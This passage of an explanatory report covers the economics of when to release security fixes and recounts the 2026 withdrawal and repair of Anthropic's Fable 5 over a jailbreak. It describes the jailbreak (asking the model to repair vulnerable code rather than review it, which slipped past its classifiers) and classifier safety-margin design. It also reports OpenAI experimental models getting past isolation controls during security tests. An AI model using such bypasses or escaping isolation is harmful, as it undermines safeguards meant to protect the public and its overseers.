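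They then worked out what would have happened to a company that used five common programs, including Microsoft Office and Acrobat Reader. For each month, they compared the versions the company would have had installed with the versions each campaign could attack. A campaign counted as a potential success if the company ever had one of those versions installed after the campaign had begun.

| Policy | Updates installed over 12 years | Campaigns that could succeed |
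|---|---|---|
| Every update, at once | 360 | 22% to 58% |
| Every update, after 1 month | 357 | 58% to 64% |
| Only after a flaw becomes public, with a 1-month delay | 44 | 61% to 67% |
| Every update, after 3 months | 350 | 72% to 75% |
| Only after a flaw becomes public, with a 3-month delay | 44 | 74% to 76% |
| Every update, after 7 months | 337 | 86% to 88% |
| Only after a flaw becomes public, with a 7-month delay | 44 | 85% to 86% |

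The figures are ranges because most reports gave only the month of an attack. The lower figure applies if the company installed each month's updates before that month's attacks, and the higher one applies if it installed them afterwards.

The selective policy carried almost the same risk as installing everything with the same delay, but needed only 12% of the updates. If 5% of updates broke something, the company with a one-month delay would have had about two bad updates instead of 18 over 12 years. Di Tizio and colleagues also tested giving the company advance notice of flaws that weren't public yet, but this made no significant difference.

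The study provides much less evidence about the first few weeks after a patch, when the decision is hardest. Waiting a month multiplied the odds of compromise by 4.9 if updates came before attacks, but by only about 1.3 if attacks came first. The study's dates are monthly, so they can't show which assumption is closer to the truth.

Replaying old attacks also fails to capture how real attackers respond to what defenders do. *When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules* (2025) uses a game-theoretic model to argue that a replay can therefore rank patching policies in the wrong order. Its vulnerabilities are synthetic, so it shows that this can happen but not how often. In *VulnGym* (2026), Della Penna, Parracino and colleagues instead trained a simulated attacker against a defender who kept patching. Policies based on severity scores alone did worse than ones that considered which machines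 mattered most. The best policy varied with the organisation, its network and its attacker.

### What faster exploit writing has changed

AI models can now turn some patches into exploits within hours, so if an administrator waits ten days to patch an exposed machine, attackers may have a working exploit for nearly all of that time. Beattie and colleagues assumed that the chance of a break-in starts low when a patch comes out and rises as attack tools spread, which was reasonable in 2002 but no longer always holds.

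The selective policy relied on attackers exploiting only a few vulnerabilities. The 86 groups used only 118 different vulnerabilities in 12 years, and they often used the same ones, probably because good exploits took scarce experts a long time to write. Xiao and colleagues argue that monthly releases and rollouts lasting several weeks also depend on those experts being scarce. They estimate that one person without special expertise can now turn a month's patches into exploits in an afternoon for a few thousand dollars. One of Mythos Preview's full Windows exploits used a flaw that Microsoft had rated unlikely to be exploited. Even if attackers used to ignore a certain kind of flaw, a company can no longer safely skip the fix for it.

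Di Tizio and colleagues also suggest that infrequent updates can help because an older version may not contain the newest vulnerable code. This is less reassuring now that AI can help attackers exploit bugs that are decades old. Their results still support treating feature updates differently from security fixes, since a company that skips a feature update loses little protection and avoids the risk that the update breaks something.

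### Estimating the chance of attack

The hardest number to find is h. Di Tizio and colleagues call estimating the probability of being attacked an unsolved problem, and their percentages apply only to companies that come under attack. Beattie and colleagues told administrators to measure that probability locally, which is sensible but hard to do.

For a flaw with a CVE number, Shaffer and Voicu (2026), in *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard*, offer a rough method. They convert the flaw's 30-day EPSS estimate, P, into a daily rate:

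h = −ln(1 − P) / 30

The Langflow flaw shows how badly this can go wrong. Its EPSS estimate of 0.47% in early July gives an h of about 0.00016. With the other numbers from the invented example, the best wait would have been about eight days, even though CISA was confirming real attacks at the time. The late August estimate of 29% gives an h of about 0.011, which is just high enough for immediate release. Jailbreaks normally have no EPSS estimate, so AI developers have to guess h from their own records and from how easily their tools find the same attack again.

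The daily chance also changes over time. Shaffer and Voicu fitted a curve to 1,362 flaws in the KEV catalogue and found that the risk was highest just after publication. On that curve, about 13% of the first month's risk falls on the first day, compared with 3% if every day were equally risky. A constant h therefore understates the risk of a short delay once a flaw is public. For a flaw that only its finder and the developer know about, the risk may start low and jump when someone else finds it.

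In the invented example, the developer doesn't need to know the exact chance of attack, only whether it is above or below 1% a day. If it can't tell, it can compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. Releasing at once when the true chance is 0.1% wastes about $134,000 compared with the best wait. Waiting 4.6 days when the true chance is 5% wastes about $1.9 million. If those are the only two possibilities, releasing at once is better than waiting 4.6 days unless the developer is at least 93% sure that the chance is 0.1%.

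### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that a released fix ends the danger. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) describes experiments in which a defender changed a program's code in 117 rounds and an attacker who kept adapting won 115. In one round, a test confirmed that the original exploit no longer worked, but the attacker read the patch and got in another way. The rounds came from continuing sessions, so they aren't 117 independent tests of a patch. But if a fix stops only half of the attacks, releasing it a day earlier prevents about half as much loss. In the invented example, the chance of attack would then have to be about 2% a day, not 1%, to justify immediate release.

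A developer also usually has many flaws to deal with at once, including some it hasn't found. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models a stream of flaws and finds that patching faster may help very little if the developer can't keep up with attackers in finding them. In the model, a developer with a fixed budget does best by balancing discovery and patching. Engineers who spend a week perfecting one release date might do more good by looking for the next flaw.

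The calculation is also hard to use when the possible losses are very large. If misuse of a model could cause $1 trillion of harm, and the other numbers stay the same, releasing the fix immediately is best whenever the daily chance of attack exceeds one in ten million, which is too small a chance for anyone to estimate. Shaffer and Voicu note that even for ordinary breaches, a standard way of modelling losses understates the most extreme ones. Any dollar value placed on some harms, such as mass deaths, is also controversial.

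A bad fix could be catastrophic too, for example if a retrained classifier stopped one weapons jailbreak and let another through. B would then be as hard to estimate as D, and the formula would give an exact-looking answer based on two guesses. The formula also compares only release dates, so it leaves out the option of switching off the dangerous capability until the fix is ready. When a single attack could be catastrophic, that option is usually safer than trying to find the best date.

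### Who bears the loss

Even with perfect numbers, a developer may choose the wrong day because someone else will bear the losses from an attack. Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* gives an example from cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud even though they spent less on security.

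The formula shows how this affects a release date. Suppose that the chance of attack is 5% a day and the developer would bear only 10% of the $10 million loss, but all of the cost of a broken fix. Its own best wait is then about 1.5 days instead of none. By waiting, it saves itself about $33,000 in expected costs and raises the total for everyone by about $634,000. The developer doesn't have to be malicious or bad at arithmetic for this to happen. (If it bore the same share of both costs, its best wait would be the right one, since only the ratio between them affects the date.)

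One possible remedy is to make developers pay for more of the harm. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product for liability purposes, and applies to products that go on the market after 8 December 2026. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the defect comes from a lack of updates that were needed for safety and within its control. It also cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person.

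But the directive compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used solely for work, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. If the hypothetical email assistant leaked a company's contracts, the company would get nothing under these rules. A private user whose letters leaked might also struggle to claim for the data, because the files would still be intact, although other laws could help.

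On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 AI agents took part, according to the complaint, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its experimental models got past controls meant to isolate them during security tests. The state alleges that the company ignored warning signs and misled the public. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, and the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations. The case could affect how much of the harm to outsiders AI developers expect to pay for, although it isn't about a late fix.

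August and Tunca (2011), in *Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security?*, concluded that making software makers liable for losses would not improve overall welfare in the short run. It could in the long run, by encouraging investment in security, if attacks on unknown flaws were rare enough. *Security Patch Management* models a software maker and a customer who each set their own patching schedule. Total losses are lowest when the customer installs patches as the maker releases them, but the two may not choose matching schedules on their own. Sharing the costs of patching could bring the schedules together, but liability alone could not.

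The developer of a hosted model both releases and installs fixes, so it doesn't have to match a customer's schedule. One of the objections to liability therefore doesn't apply, and the developer's share of the loss is the main remaining factor that could lead it to release a fix earlier or later than is best for its users.

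## The withdrawal and repair of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models over a jailbreak. Fable 5, which was on general sale, stayed offline for 19 days and returned with a stricter safety classifier. Officials and the company gave conflicting accounts of the hours before the order, but the main dates are clear.

| Date (US Eastern time) | Event |
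|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive tells the treasury secretary about a jailbreak of Fable 5 |
| 12 June, about 1 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | The Commerce Department's export-control order arrives |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Users lose access |
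| 16 June | A first round of talks ends without agreement |
| 26 June | The Commerce Department lets selected organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department withdraws the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. Fable 5 relies on its safeguards, especially its classifiers, to keep the most dangerous hacking abilities from the public. Someone who got past all of these safeguards would have had something close to Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts.

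### What Amazon's researchers found

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5's safeguards in the days after the launch. Anthropic later showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) summarises her account of it. The researchers gave Fable 5 programs with known vulnerabilities. The model refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the repairs to find the flaws. The researchers also turned the model's output into scripts that tested the repairs, though they had to do this by hand. In one case, according to Anthropic, the model wrote code that demonstrated how to exploit a vulnerability.

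A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had also claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its release. Anthropic replied that some of the published answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only public information, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. In Anthropic's view, the hacker had only bypassed the model's refusals, which leaves the classifiers running because they are separate systems. Amazon's technique was harder to dismiss because it got past the classifiers.

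### From the report to the order

Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic what it had found. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on a call with White House officials about something else, and they suggested that he tell Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary. A source in Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) says instead that Amazon was responding to the administration's request for feedback. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials, but doesn't say what they had found.

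Senior officials met on the morning of Friday 12 June. A White House official told Politico that the administration had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency and felt it had "proof". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then joined three calls with about half a dozen officials. He argued that the bypass was narrow and asked for more time and information, but didn't agree to withdraw the model.

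The order was an "is informed" letter, which notifies a particular company that it needs an export licence. Anthropic needed a licence before it gave any foreign national access to a Mythos or Fable model. US export rules count access by a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

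The order was poorly suited to the flaw. In theory, it let US citizens keep using a model that the government believed they could jailbreak, while barring foreign customers who had no interest in hacking. In practice, it was "tantamount to a blanket ban", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*. Officials may have used export law because they had few other options. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* points out that the United States has no clear, public process for restricting access to a private company's model.

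### Whether Anthropic refused to act

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A senior White House official said the export controls were "a last resort" after hours of begging the company to cooperate. Another source told Axios the order would never have happened if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access". Officials found Amodei's position baffling because they had heard him compare the dangers of his company's technology to those of a nuclear bomb.

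People close to Anthropic deny that it refused to fix anything. They say officials gave no details of the threat and set a 90-minute deadline.

Both accounts could be roughly right. Ninety minutes is too short to train and test a classifier, so a demand to fix or withdraw the model was in practice a demand to withdraw it. Amodei wouldn't commit to a withdrawal without more evidence, and officials may well have interpreted this as a refusal to do anything. Neither side describes an offer to block only the reported behaviour that evening while they argued about the rest.

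The jailbreak probably wasn't the only reason for the order. The letter also covered Mythos 5, which vetted partners used with fewer safeguards, and a gap in Fable 5's classifiers can't easily explain why those partners lost access too. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said that officials also suspected a China-linked group of having used Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House hadn't raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. But Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier over a foreign organisation's access to Mythos. Anthropic was also in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, though Sacks said the dispute had nothing to do with the order.

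Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department undersecretary responsible for export controls, gave the fullest official explanation when he appeared before Congress in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He also confirmed that other departments hadn't formally reviewed it, and said the rules didn't require them to. The case is therefore imperfect evidence of how governments respond to jailbreaks, because officials who had worried only about Amazon's finding and trusted Anthropic more might have given the company more time.

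### The safety margin

Anthropic considered the finding minor partly because of how it had set up Fable 5's classifiers. Much of cybersecurity is dual use, meaning the same skills help both attackers and defenders. Anthropic sorts requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
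| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests but still block a large share |
| Benign | Debugging, repairing simple or already identified flaws | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Most of what Anthropic calls the safety margin consists of low-risk requests that the classifiers block. The company would prefer to allow these requests, but blocking them makes it less likely that something dangerous gets through.

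This helps against jailbreaks. Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100 for how dangerous it looks, and only requests scoring 70 or more can do real harm. An attacker finds a phrasing that makes any request look 25 points safer. If the classifier blocks everything from 70 up, the attacker can get answers to requests that would normally score as high as 94. If it blocks everything from 40 up, the attacker can only get answers to requests that would normally score up to 64, which are harmless. A phrasing that lowered scores by more than 30 points would defeat this margin too. The lower threshold also stops ordinary users from getting answers to harmless requests that score between 40 and 69.

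Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier model. It argues that Amazon's technique entered the margin but did not get past it, because the model did only routine defensive work.

A large margin makes a jailbreak harder for outsiders to judge. Anthropic had built a classifier to stop a certain kind of request, Amazon got such a request through, and Anthropic then explained that the request had never been dangerous. The explanation was consistent with the system's design, but officials who had just heard about a breach understandably found it unconvincing.

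### How serious the jailbreak was

On the evening of the order, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described the vulnerabilities in the demonstration Anthropic had reviewed as minor and already known. The company later tested other models on the examples in Amazon's report and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small and much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration.

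Many outside security experts agreed with Anthropic. Moussouris, who had reviewed the report at Anthropic's request, argued that defenders need to be able to ask a model to repair code and test the result, and that this is among the most valuable things it can do for them. About 100 security professionals also signed an open letter calling on the government to lift the controls. They wrote that Mythos-class models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good".

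Officials saw it very differently. According to one account in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. If that were true, the jailbreak would have been extremely serious. Sacks argued that it is hard to call a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon anything but extremely serious, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. But the government hasn't published evidence that the technique unlocked the model's full hacking abilities, and the descriptions from people who read Amazon's report don't support that claim.

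Anthropic's tests show that the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, but they don't show the most that the technique could have produced. Amazon used code with known flaws, which weaker models could also find. If someone had tried the technique on code with a flaw that only a Mythos-class model can find, and Fable 5 had repaired it, the technique would have exposed the ability that Anthropic most wants to block. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such ability, but a test on easy flaws is weak evidence about hard ones. Testing the technique on flaws that are harder to find would have done much to settle the argument, but neither side has described doing so.

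Anthropic and the administration also disagreed about what standard to apply. Anthropic warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt new releases across the industry. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, offers some evidence for this. It notes that the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in April, within six hours of starting to test it. That jailbreak was much broader than Amazon's, and GPT-5.5 was still publicly available in June. An administration official answered that other models weren't national security threats because they didn't exceed the level Mythos had set. This is a fair reason to treat a jailbreak of Fable 5 more strictly, but only if the jailbreak gives access to the abilities that set the model apart.

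Officials also complained, correctly, that Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway. CNAS, citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that the British institute had developed a jailbreak of Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Anthropic said at launch that it didn't think perfect resistance was possible. It relied on making jailbreaks narrow or difficult to develop, monitored for the ones that worked, and kept customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate. People close to the company say it told the government about the release several times beforehand and heard no objection.

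Two weeks after the order, CNAS still described the severity as contested and didn't take a side. It recommended that CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, and the National Security Agency set up a standing process to reproduce each reported jailbreak and variations of it, test it against other companies' models and assess how dangerous it is. The assessment would cover how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on, whether it keeps working in long conversations and agent tasks, what it lets users do, and how many people can get hold of it. The response could then range from a patch, through limiting access to verified users, to cutting off the public, which the government went almost straight to in June.

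### The repair and its price

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and Anthropic says that what occasionally gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. CAISI, which belongs to the department that had issued the order, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, according to Anthropic.

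The 99% figure covers one known technique. Anthropic gave no figure for attackers who adapt to the new classifier, and many of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also looked nearly perfect against fixed attacks.

The fix mainly inconvenienced programmers. The new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and Fable 5 then passes them to Opus 4.8. Anthropic told users about this and promised to refine the classifier over the following weeks, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. It didn't say how many more requests were affected. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would only weaken the model for defenders. She seems to have been wrong that the technique couldn't be blocked, but largely right that blocking it would make the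 model less useful.

It is unclear how much the repair improved safety. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests, so an attacker looking for flaws as easy to find as those in Amazon's report may lose very little. The repair matters more if the technique could have got Fable 5 to find harder flaws, which Opus 4.8 is more likely to miss. Another reason for the repair was that press reports had described the technique by the time Fable 5 returned, so anyone could try it.

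### Hours to withdraw, weeks to return

Anthropic disabled both models less than five hours after the letter arrived. The 19 days that followed are a poor measure of how long the repair took, because negotiation caused much of the delay. Peng and colleagues' experiments suggest that retraining a classifier can take hours, with more time for checking, but Anthropic hasn't said when its new one was ready. Senior technical staff were in Washington by 14 June, the talks had stalled by 16 June, and reports of a possible deal appeared on 18 June. The department then let some users return to Mythos 5 four days before it cleared Fable 5. In its 26 June letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), it cited "significant progress" and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards and releases.

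Users lost the whole model, even for writing, research and other work unrelated to the flaw. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explained to clients that companies that had built Fable 5 into their products risked interruptions, though Anthropic's other models stayed available. The order, which was meant to reduce cyberattacks, also took Mythos 5 away from partners who were using it to find and fix vulnerabilities, so it may have left some flaws open for longer.

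Neither side argued that a severe flaw could wait. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair legal process, and it has since promised immediate mitigation for the worst jailbreaks, under a severity scale it drafted after the dispute. The two sides disagreed about the size of the loss, which is D in the formula for timing a fix. Officials feared a very large loss, while Anthropic thought the extra loss was close to zero because an attacker without Fable 5 could get the same help from another model. With estimates that far apart, immediate withdrawal looks obviously right to officials and absurd to Anthropic, and more careful calculation wouldn't have settled the dispute.

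A narrower measure would probably have been a better first step. Anthropic could have sent all requests to repair code to Opus 4.8 for a few days while both sides tested the technique on harder flaws. It had launched Fable 5 with a similarly broad block on biology. Programmers would have been annoyed, but most other users would hardly have noticed. But if the official account is right that the bypass opened the model's full hacking abilities, a block put together in an afternoon would have been too easy to evade, and taking Fable 5 offline until the tests were done would have been reasonable.

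The case also shows how little time a developer may get to fix a flaw privately. Anthropic released Fable 5 on a Tuesday, and Amazon's finding had reached the treasury secretary by Thursday, so the company had at most two days instead of the customary 90. Kessler told Congress that AI companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models. If a developer expects officials to use those tools within a day of hearing about a jailbreak, it has good reason to prepare a temporary block and a quick test against weaker models before anyone reports a jailbreak.
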